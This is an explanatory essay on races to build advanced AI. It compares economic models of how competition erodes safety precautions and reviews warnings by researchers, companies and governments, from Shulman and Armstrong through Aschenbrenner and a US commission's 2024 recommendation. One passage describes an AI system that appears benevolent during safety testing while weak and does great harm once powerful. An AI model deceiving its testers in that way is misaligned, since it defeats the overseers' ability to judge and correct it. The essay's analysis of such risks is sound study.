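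In Stafford and colleagues' model, whether states wait depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the weaker version will end the race, in victory or disaster. If the product is no more than twice the lower disaster risk, or 0.02 in the example, both states wait until the technology is safe. Between that level and a second threshold, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. Above the second threshold, the laggard gambles and a tie is safer. They proved this pattern for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, and their numerical calculations suggest that a tie is also safer at high enmity in many other cases.

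This result partly conflicts with the 2013 model, in which a larger lead always allows the leader to take more precautions when capabilities are public. In both models, a laggard that is hopelessly far behind has no chance of winning and gives up. The models differ when the laggard is behind but still capable. In the 2013 model, that laggard loses for certain, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the 2022 draft, it can deploy a poorly understood system before the leader has won. The leader then has its own reason to hurry, since winning quickly can prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

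Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a third country might conclude from their work that it should help the laggard catch up or help the leader get further ahead, but they caution against relying on this implication. They suggest that reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying the technology may be more effective. In their main model, lower enmity never raises the risk, whereas closing a gap can raise or lower it.

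They also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, a race with a leader and a laggard has three patterns:

- If deploying at the limit carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold back, and they deploy only a safer version if the laggard draws level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states deploy their most powerful versions if they become tied.
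- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

A research advance that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely, because states would start to use versions they had considered too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because states would already be deploying everything they could. When enmity is higher, states will deploy at higher risk, so a safety improvement is less likely to make them less cautious.

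When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues look at the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse than these results suggest. The model also fixes the speed of research, so states can deploy too early but can't speed up research by spending more on it.

### Luck, and what rivals know

Both states in that model can see how much the other knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a draft later published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, varied this knowledge and let luck affect who wins. Luck matters more when the race is less decisive.

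When neither state knows any capabilities, the later model's formula shows how much luck matters. With enmity and µ both held at 1, two states in the 2013 model each choose a safety level of 0.5. In the later model, they choose about 0.65 at a decisiveness of 6 and take every precaution at a decisiveness of 2.

To allow for harm caused by the loser, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's precautions a weight of γ (gamma) and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, and multiply the uninformed states' safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*). If the two states' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, each state chooses only half as much safety as it would if the winner's precautions alone mattered. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses three quarters as much. (This assumes that neither state would otherwise have chosen total safety.)

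Emery-Xu and colleagues use nuclear weapons programmes, as well as the Cold War missile and satellite races, to illustrate how information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and did not start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, did not do so partly because everyone knew roughly how far ahead the established nuclear powers were. Other explanations fit these cases equally well, including the threat of international retaliation and the benefits of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The examples make both effects plausible but can't show which is more common.

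### Firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms develop AI and can change their pace at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can develop at full speed. The firms face a risk of disaster only when at least one firm's capability exceeds what this knowledge can handle. Both then share the risk, which depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

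A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh found three possibilities:

- If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level won't permanently keep pace with safety.
- At intermediate levels of risk, racing and a slower pace are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the risk is high, the slower pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

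A simple example shows why danger encourages restraint. Suppose that racing together would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If the firms slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow only 5% a year. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year, both firms earn more in expectation by slowing down together. But one of them might still gain by racing ahead alone, which is why Fudenberg and Koh need separate thresholds for equilibrium.

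Firms can sustain a slower pace more easily when safety progresses faster or when they care more about future profits, but neither guarantees that they will. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing may remain an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race may see no reason to stop.

In the slower equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader may stop until either safety or its rival catches up. The laggard's speed is harmless in this model because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard is dangerous because it deploys a system that it doesn't understand. A laggard therefore threatens everyone only if weaker systems can also cause disasters.

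Secrecy is harmful in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more attractive. In the 2013 model, secrecy can improve safety, but the teams cannot respond to each other, so that result may not apply to companies that watch each other for years.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about their own profits and know how large the risk is. If the firms also cared about the harm to society, they would find it easier to hold back. If they underestimated the danger, they might race when the true risk would have justified restraint.

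### Shared danger and the number of laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, separates two reasons why a laboratory might go too fast: it wants to win a commercial prize, and its speed also endangers competitors, whose losses it has no reason to count. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable, while its spending on safety stays at 5%. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory ruins them all.

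To slow down by a month, a laboratory must expect a large enough reduction in danger. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. With *N* laboratories, the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the chance of winning, and π (pi) is the prize's share of what is at stake for the industry. The first term is larger than *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second is the pull of the prize. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% per month of delay. If the three had to choose one common pace, they would accept an extra month for a reduction of just 0.25%, since none of them could get ahead of the others.

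In Gan's main scenario, the three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming work to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. If they kept to a common pace, the period would grow to 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted κ so that the laboratories would choose that speed. If the assumed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common pace reduces it to 3.8%.

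A less decisive contest is also safer in this model, as it is in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Halving the advantage of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Laboratories respond to extra spending on safety by taking somewhat more risk, but not enough to cancel the benefit. If every laboratory has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, competing laboratories develop faster, but the risk still falls to 54%.

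Gan also tested the objection that a cautious laboratory would just hand the lead to its rivals. If one of the three laboratories slows almost to a halt, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Part of the increase comes from assuming that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are, so each laboratory's share of it shrinks as more join. Gan also considered an alternative in which each new laboratory adds its own danger. Individual laboratories may then slow down as competitors join, but the total risk still rose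 in every case he calculated, from one laboratory to five.

Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. An important difference is that new laboratories in Gan's model bring their own computers. Danger rises with the number of competitors in both models, which makes this one of the better-supported claims about races, at least in theory.

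Gan's result on openness is that if all the laboratories immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would slow to a common pace, because none could get ahead. Such publication gives competitors the technology itself, whereas the public information in the 2013 model covers only how capable their rivals are. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it may reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. Stafford and colleagues thought that openness between states could increase the danger by enabling a state that was hopelessly behind to compete.

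### Where the models agree and conflict

The next table compares the later models with the 2013 results. Only the two models of races between states include a measure of hostility. The others deal with developers that compete for profits and prizes. Gan, like Han and colleagues, assumes that all competitors start from the same position, so neither tests whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

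| Change | 2013 model | Later models that agree | Later models that conflict or add conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hostility | Less safety | Emery-Xu and colleagues; *Safety Not Guaranteed* | None |
| A closer race | Less safety if capabilities are public | Emery-Xu and colleagues; *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak | *Safety Not Guaranteed*: a tie can be safer if the laggard is hostile and capable. Fudenberg and Koh: a leader may pause until its rival catches up |
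| More rivals | Usually more danger | Han and colleagues, in short races; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan, on total risk | Gan: each laboratory may slow down if every new one adds its own danger |
| More information about rivals | Safest if nobody knows any capabilities; public knowledge can be worse than private | Emery-Xu and colleagues, on ignorance and on decisive races | Emery-Xu and colleagues: public knowledge is safer in less decisive races. Fudenberg and Koh: hidden progress makes restraint harder |

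## Warnings by researchers and institutions, 2009 to 2023

A formal model starts with competitors who want to win and must give something up to be careful. People who warned about a race in prose had to explain who the competitors would be, which precautions they would drop and why they couldn't agree to keep them. Most wrote that competition could or might erode precautions, and few firmly predicted that it would.

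### States and the intelligence explosion

Shulman wrote in 2009 about software at least as capable as skilled people, which would design its own successors. On the view he discussed, progress would then become too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise. Opponents of regulation sometimes cited failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman discussed how AI differs from that case.

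Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in 2011. They worried mainly about AI that speeds up all research. A state might start an "AI Manhattan Project" to have such AI to itself for a few months or years. They were less worried about drones and other automated weapons, because a state slightly behind in those can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

The danger of a nuclear bomb lies mostly in its use, whereas advanced AI might cause a catastrophe while people are still developing it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a test could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, and a formal analysis confirmed it after the tests. Political leaders therefore never had to choose between having the bomb and avoiding a serious risk to the whole world. Shulman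 and Armstrong concluded that we can learn little from this history about how leaders would make that choice.

Safety tests might not show whether an AI system is dangerous. A system with almost any goal can achieve more of it with more resources, so it might appear benevolent during testing, while it is weak, and do great harm once it is powerful. Shulman and Armstrong thought developers could very probably avoid such outcomes if they had plenty of time, worked together carefully and abandoned the riskier approaches. But they wrote that an arms race "might not permit such caution", because a disaster would threaten everyone while the benefits of finishing first would go to one state. They presented this as a possibility and gave no probability.

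Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. States can live with one more nuclear power, since deterrence has worked so far, but any state that set off an intelligence explosion would put all the others at risk. Because AI is also useful, they expected governments to accept an outright ban only if there was strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They saw more hope in agreements that allowed slower development and shared the benefits. They also thought early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

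### Safety knowledge that rivals keep secret

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, described another way a race could reduce safety. According to a later update to Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Bostrom proposed that competing teams would be unable to share what they learned about controlling AI. Suppose that one laboratory discovers a flaw in a safety test that the whole field relies on, and keeps it secret. Its rivals will go on trusting the test, and their systems will be more dangerous than necessary, even if they want to be careful and spend as much on safety as before.

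Tomasik replied that rival teams would also keep their discoveries about capabilities secret, which would slow everyone down, and he couldn't tell whether the overall effect would be good or bad. That probably depends on whether knowledge about capabilities or knowledge about safety leaks more easily. Anyone who uses a product can see its new capabilities, and competitors can try to copy them, while a method for detecting hidden faults may stay inside the company that invented it.

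### The Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are a list of 23 norms signed by 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, by the institute's count. The fifth principle is that teams developing AI should avoid cutting corners on safety. It makes no prediction and does not specify whether the teams belong to companies or governments. The eighteenth principle is that an arms race should be avoided in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

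*Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) reports the computer scientist Dan Weld's practical objection to the weapons principle. Because a race needs at least two sides, each can claim that it isn't racing and blame the other, so Weld asked what force such a principle could have. The same objection applies to the principle on safety standards, since a team that shortens its tests can always say that its rivals did so first.

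In her later article on the safety principle, Conn expected companies to be the ones in a hurry. She wrote that teams that wanted to be first might not take the time to check every part of their programs and designs. She quoted Elon Musk, who said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that racing at the expense of safety makes sense for developers only if they think the benefits will go disproportionately to them, and he called it selfish. John Havens, of the engineering association IEEE, doubted that careful companies had to lose, because work on safety standards could lead them to better products that people trusted more.

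In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

This promise addresses the mechanism in the 2013 model, in which a front runner cuts its precautions because a hostile laggard might overtake it. A laggard that has promised to help is no longer a threat, so the front runner can keep its precautions. But the promise covers only a rival with good values and a concern for safety, not a careless one, and the Charter has no procedure for deciding who qualifies. The Charter also says that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, so OpenAI meant to keep competing until a rival met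 the Charter's conditions.

OpenAI mentioned the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on shareholders' returns that would reduce the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) left the clause out of a new list of OpenAI's principles, though he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with other AGI projects on safety problems before going further.

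### Talk of a race as a cause

In a paper that jointly won the best paper award at its 2018 conference, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about both an AI race and the language of a race. They argued that a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also argued that describing AI development as a race carries its own risks, even if no race is under way. They therefore asked what AI researchers could do in response and looked for ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration.

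This claim makes sense if developers act on what they expect of each other. In the earlier example with fines, a developer does better to keep its precautions as long as it is more than 80% sure its rival will do the same. Suppose it is 90% sure, but its confidence drops to 70% when politicians and newspapers start to describe a race. It now does better to cut its precautions, although neither the technology nor its rival's plans have changed. If the rival thinks the same way, both will cut their precautions, and the descriptions of a race will have led them into one.

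The philosopher David Chalmers came across similar reasoning before 2010, in a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Chalmers says they discussed whether the US military might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers gave China as an example. The argument applies even if China has no such programme, as long as the US thinks it might.

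One of the best-known versions of the claim appeared in *Killer Apps*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By then more than a dozen governments had announced national plans for AI, and China aimed to lead the world by 2030. Scharre thought the real danger was that countries would rush unsafe systems into use because they believed they were in a race, not that any of them would fall behind. He also wrote that there was no need to fear a robot uprising. His warning, unlike Shulman and Armstrong's, doesn't depend on superintelligence and could come true with fairly ordinary military software.

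In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) said there was no AI arms race, but feared that competitors who believed in one would cut corners on testing. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* later warned that companies might neglect safety research for the same reason.

It is hard to show that race rhetoric alone erodes safety precautions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers. When rhetoric and competition increase together, either could lead a developer to shorten a safety test. The missile gap of the late 1950s suggests that a false belief can be enough to make a government build weapons faster, but we would need a similar case in which a false belief led a government or company to give up precautions.

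A friend of Tomasik's objected that publicity about an AI race might lead governments to take the idea seriously and start racing earlier. Tomasik thought the risk was small. He argued that powerful AI was already familiar from films, and that governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate before they had much to lose.

### What makes cooperation easier

In 2019, Askell and colleagues turned to what companies could do. They listed five factors that make a company more willing to develop AI responsibly. High trust means confidence that other companies will be careful too. The other four concern the payoffs. With *a* for the payoff when both companies are careful, *b* for being careful alone, *c* for cutting precautions alone and *d* for when both cut them, a company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* should be careful if

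*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The example with fines has *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2.5 and *d* = 2, which gives the threshold of 80%. The table shows how changing one payoff at a time reduces the trust a company needs. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Companies gain more if all are careful | *a* rises from 3 to 3.5 | 67% |
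| Low exposure | A careful company loses less to a careless one | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 67% |
| Low advantage | A careless company gains less from a careful one | *c* falls from 2.5 to 2 | 67% |
| Shared downside | Companies do worse if all are careless | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 67% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder in products they sold in the European Union, so a company that switched had little to fear from one that didn't (low exposure). A company that ignores the USB connector standard gains little, because its product won't work with most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident damaged trust in the whole industry, American nuclear companies set up and paid for a private inspection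 body (shared downside).

Some conditions make cooperation harder. If the leading companies are closely matched, each has more to gain from cutting precautions while its rivals are careful. A company that underestimates the danger sees less reason to hold back, and more cautious companies that know this have less reason to trust it. A company that visibly stops trusting its rivals also gives them grounds to stop trusting it. Askell and colleagues therefore stressed openness about what companies intend and do. They recommended correcting false beliefs about the risks, doing joint research, increasing outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

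Companies could agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete to build the better product. But Askell and colleagues' examples of self-regulation suggest that a voluntary agreement may need government backing. The nuclear inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the American chemical industry, possibly because a federal regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose serious penalties.

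OpenAI also described what cutting corners might look like more concretely than most of these authors did. In one hypothetical case, a company releases an image recognition system after limited testing in its own offices because it fears a competitor will release one first. In another, a company sells drone software with a feature that is supposed to explain the software's decisions. The company knows the explanations are misleading, but regulators lack the expertise to notice, and people discover the problem only after a catastrophe.

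Askell and colleagues thought that companies could in theory keep cutting safety precautions until even the winner barely benefited from winning. But they called it an "open question" whether a race would create such a problem, and how bad it would be. They also noted that their analysis treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They didn't believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point about the language of a race.

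### The warnings of 2023

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside described a military race and a corporate race. In the military race, the precaution at stake is human control over decisions. Generals might prefer that every country automate less, but they can't trust their adversaries to hold back. Because AI reacts faster than people, they gradually let it decide when to retaliate, and a false alarm then starts a war that nobody can stop in time.

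Hendrycks and colleagues argued that leaders might accept such dangers if they expected a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons but a 99% chance of losing a war without them. That choice could be rational for each country even if the 10% included the risk of human extinction. The argument depends on leaders believing that defeat without the weapons is almost certain and about as bad as extinction. Someone who thought a country could do without the weapons and still deter an attack would reach a different conclusion.

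By 2023, researchers warning of a race could cite companies' actual behaviour. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that "a race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine in February 2023. Within weeks, its chatbot had threatened users. Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. These statements are better evidence than a hypothetical case because they show executives putting speed first and giving competition as the reason. However, they concern faults that a company can repair after release, while earlier warnings were mostly about faults that it can't.

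The overview also drew on older disasters. Ford sold the Pinto although it knew the fuel tank could explode in a crash and had calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car. Boeing hurried to match a competing Airbus aircraft, and two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people. These cases show that established companies sometimes give up safety under commercial pressure, but not how often, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked companies whose decisions had ended badly. Ford's decision was also about saving money, which even a company without rivals might want to do.

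The Boeing case complicates Askell and colleagues' explanation of why other industries don't race to the bottom. OpenAI had named airlines as an industry that benefits from vigilant governments. Regulation didn't prevent the Boeing failure, though it may make such failures rarer. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommended safety regulation, along with international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

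In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute lists 31,810 signatories. Asking every laboratory at once fits the logic of the other warnings, since a laboratory that paused alone would expect to fall behind. The demand is much easier to check than the Asilomar principle, because it specifies an action, a minimum duration and a model to measure against. The letter doesn't, however, forecast what the laboratories would do if they carried on.

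### States against companies

These authors broadly agree that competitors might fail to be careful even if they would all prefer to be. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of warnings suggests, because many of the warnings drew on the same few people. Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom wrote the 2013 model together. Tomasik later cited it to explain why racing would lead developers to skimp on safety, as did Askell and colleagues.

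The forecasts differ more on who is racing, and therefore on which precautions are at risk. Conn expected companies to test products too little before release, as did Askell and colleagues. Customers and journalists may discover such failures. Shulman and Armstrong worried that states would stop supervising a powerful system during its development, possibly in secret, and that outsiders might learn nothing until it was too late. Scharre also worried about too little testing, but of military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues covered both companies and states.

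The remedies differ too, since states have no regulator above them and would have to rely on treaties. Tomasik quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build at the time. If AI followed that pattern, treaties would mostly restrict what states didn't want anyway. OpenAI expected that finding ways for states to cooperate on safety would become more important, but its own analysis dealt with industry.

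Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. He expected powerful governments to take over or closely direct the most advanced projects anyway, and he named a race between the United States and China as one reasonable possibility. He wrote that governments that took the race seriously would encourage private developers to speed up, but might also be able to order them to stop.

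## The 2024 argument that a US lead would protect safety

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needed to get far enough ahead of China to have time for safety. He thought China would probably compete in any case and that two evenly matched rivals would abandon caution. Most others who warned about a race wanted the competitors to slow down together.

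Aschenbrenner had worked on Superalignment, OpenAI's effort to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he probably stood to gain if governments and companies spent more on it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's prediction of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the argument that a US lead would protect safety doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a particular year.

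### Superintelligence as a weapon

Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. He thought billions of automated scientists and engineers could then make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but he estimated that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argued that if research speeds up enough, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. He thought it would even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot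 factories could build thousands of interceptors.

Nobody has built these weapons, and Aschenbrenner admitted that we don't know the limits of science or what might slow it down. The rest of his argument depends heavily on this step, because a country that could lose the race and still deter an attack would have much less reason to take risks to win.

### How China could catch up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American labs. He expected China to make an enormous effort once its leaders understood what AGI would mean, and he thought it could succeed by outbuilding the United States and stealing what it couldn't invent.

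He estimated that Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, a price he thought China could afford. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest computing cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total.

The United States was further ahead in algorithms, the methods developers use to get more out of their computers. Aschenbrenner thought this advantage might soon be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought someone could explain the essential ideas in a one-hour call. He thought a spy could do even more damage by copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If China copied the weights of a system that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence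 explosion and the American lead would vanish.

In his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they changed course. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security among them, yet it rated itself at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Security against theft is a precaution, and Aschenbrenner believed that competition was already weakening it. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may fall behind other American laboratories, although the country would be better off if they all accepted it. A larger lead over China would not remove this prisoner's dilemma, because it is between American companies.

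### An agreement only after victory is in sight

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind forever. Each would be tempted to restart its programme in secret and would fear that the other had already done so.

Aschenbrenner contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could disarm the other by cheating. An agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first country to rebuild a few would have a huge advantage. He thought an agreement to hold back AI would have the same weakness if a lead of only months were decisive.

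Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, Aschenbrenner wanted it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He wrote that America had done the same with nuclear weapons and that no other approach had been shown to work.

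The nuclear precedent is weaker than Aschenbrenner suggested. Four countries besides the United States, including the Soviet Union and China, had tested bombs before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty may have stopped other countries from building bombs, but America's lead didn't stop its main rival, the Soviet Union. An AI agreement reached only after the main rival had caught up would be too late for Aschenbrenner's purposes.

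### Two months or two years

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. The country might have to delay by, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to become more confident that its systems were safe, or move a large fraction of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that a leader could "cash in" parts of its lead in this way.

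If its rival keeps to the same pace, a six-month delay would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead. Similarly, in the 2013 mathematical model, a front runner's safety level rises with its lead when capabilities are public.

Aschenbrenner wrote that with a lead of only two months, "we'd almost certainly race, no holds barred". He wanted the United States to win, yet he forecast the erosion of precautions more firmly than most of those who warned against racing. Shulman and Armstrong had written only that an arms race might leave no room for caution. Aschenbrenner said which countries would be racing, when they would stop being careful and roughly how close the race would have to be. He thought a lead of one or two months would leave no room to get safety right, while one or two years would give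 what his chapter on security called "at least a reasonable margin". He didn't say what would happen with a lead of six months.

His forecast applies to a country that might otherwise have been careful. He also thought that China, if it stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, might well skip every precaution that a responsible American project would take. He based this mostly on the Chinese government's record of repression, which is weak evidence of how carefully it would handle a technology that could threaten its rule. He acknowledged that Beijing might see AI as such a threat and impose "stifling regulation", but he didn't want to count on it.

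### A government project by 2027 or 2028

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project "by 27/28". He described this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought such a project was the only sane option.

He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, much as it had in the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within a few weeks. The change might come after an AI system hacked critical infrastructure or helped a novice make a biological weapon. He expected a few hundred researchers to have moved to a secure site by 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

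Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories were more likely to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government than to be nationalised. The venture's relationship with the Defense Department might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He wanted the project to start early, because a government that stepped in at the last moment would have no time to secure the laboratories or prepare its officials.

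### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a similar proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they listed this recommendation first among the ten, out of 32, that they considered most important.

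The Commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund broad, multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put those orders ahead of nearly all others. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

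The recommendation contains no safety conditions, such as testing, a pause or a level of risk at which the programme should stop. The USCC defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part comes close to superintelligence. The Commission therefore proposed racing through the period Aschenbrenner considered most dangerous, without the delay he thought it might require.

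Its evidence about China is in a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The Commission describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, but in AI it found the United States ahead on most measures:

- **Models:** Engineers and industry insiders interviewed in February 2024 put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind. In April, Alibaba's chairman said at least two years. By June, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by some metrics.
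- **Chips:** Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, according to one think tank.
- **Computing power:** The United States led in total computing power, and three American companies had 67% of the world's cloud market. China's three largest had about 8%.
- **Researchers:** In 2022, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China. China's share had been below 3% three years earlier.

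These figures support the claim that China was a serious competitor and catching up in some areas, but they don't show that it was racing to build AGI. The USCC's section on AI discusses China's plans for industry, surveillance and the military, but describes no Chinese AGI programme. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the Commission's evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

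The chapter also gives some reason to doubt that China would be the less careful competitor. Chinese companies had to pass a government security review and test their models' answers to between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. The Commission thought these rules might hold China's AI back. The rules mainly protect the Communist Party from criticism, so they are poor evidence that Beijing was concerned about losing control of AI. But they do show that it was willing to slow its companies down for something it cared about.

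The Commission discussed AI safety elsewhere in the chapter but included none of that discussion in its recommendation on AGI. It noted that China had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI risks. It called this engagement "surface-level" because China had made few firm commitments on military AI. It also reported that Chinese and American experts both worried that AI could lead commanders to make hasty decisions in a crisis.

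### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. It would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries.

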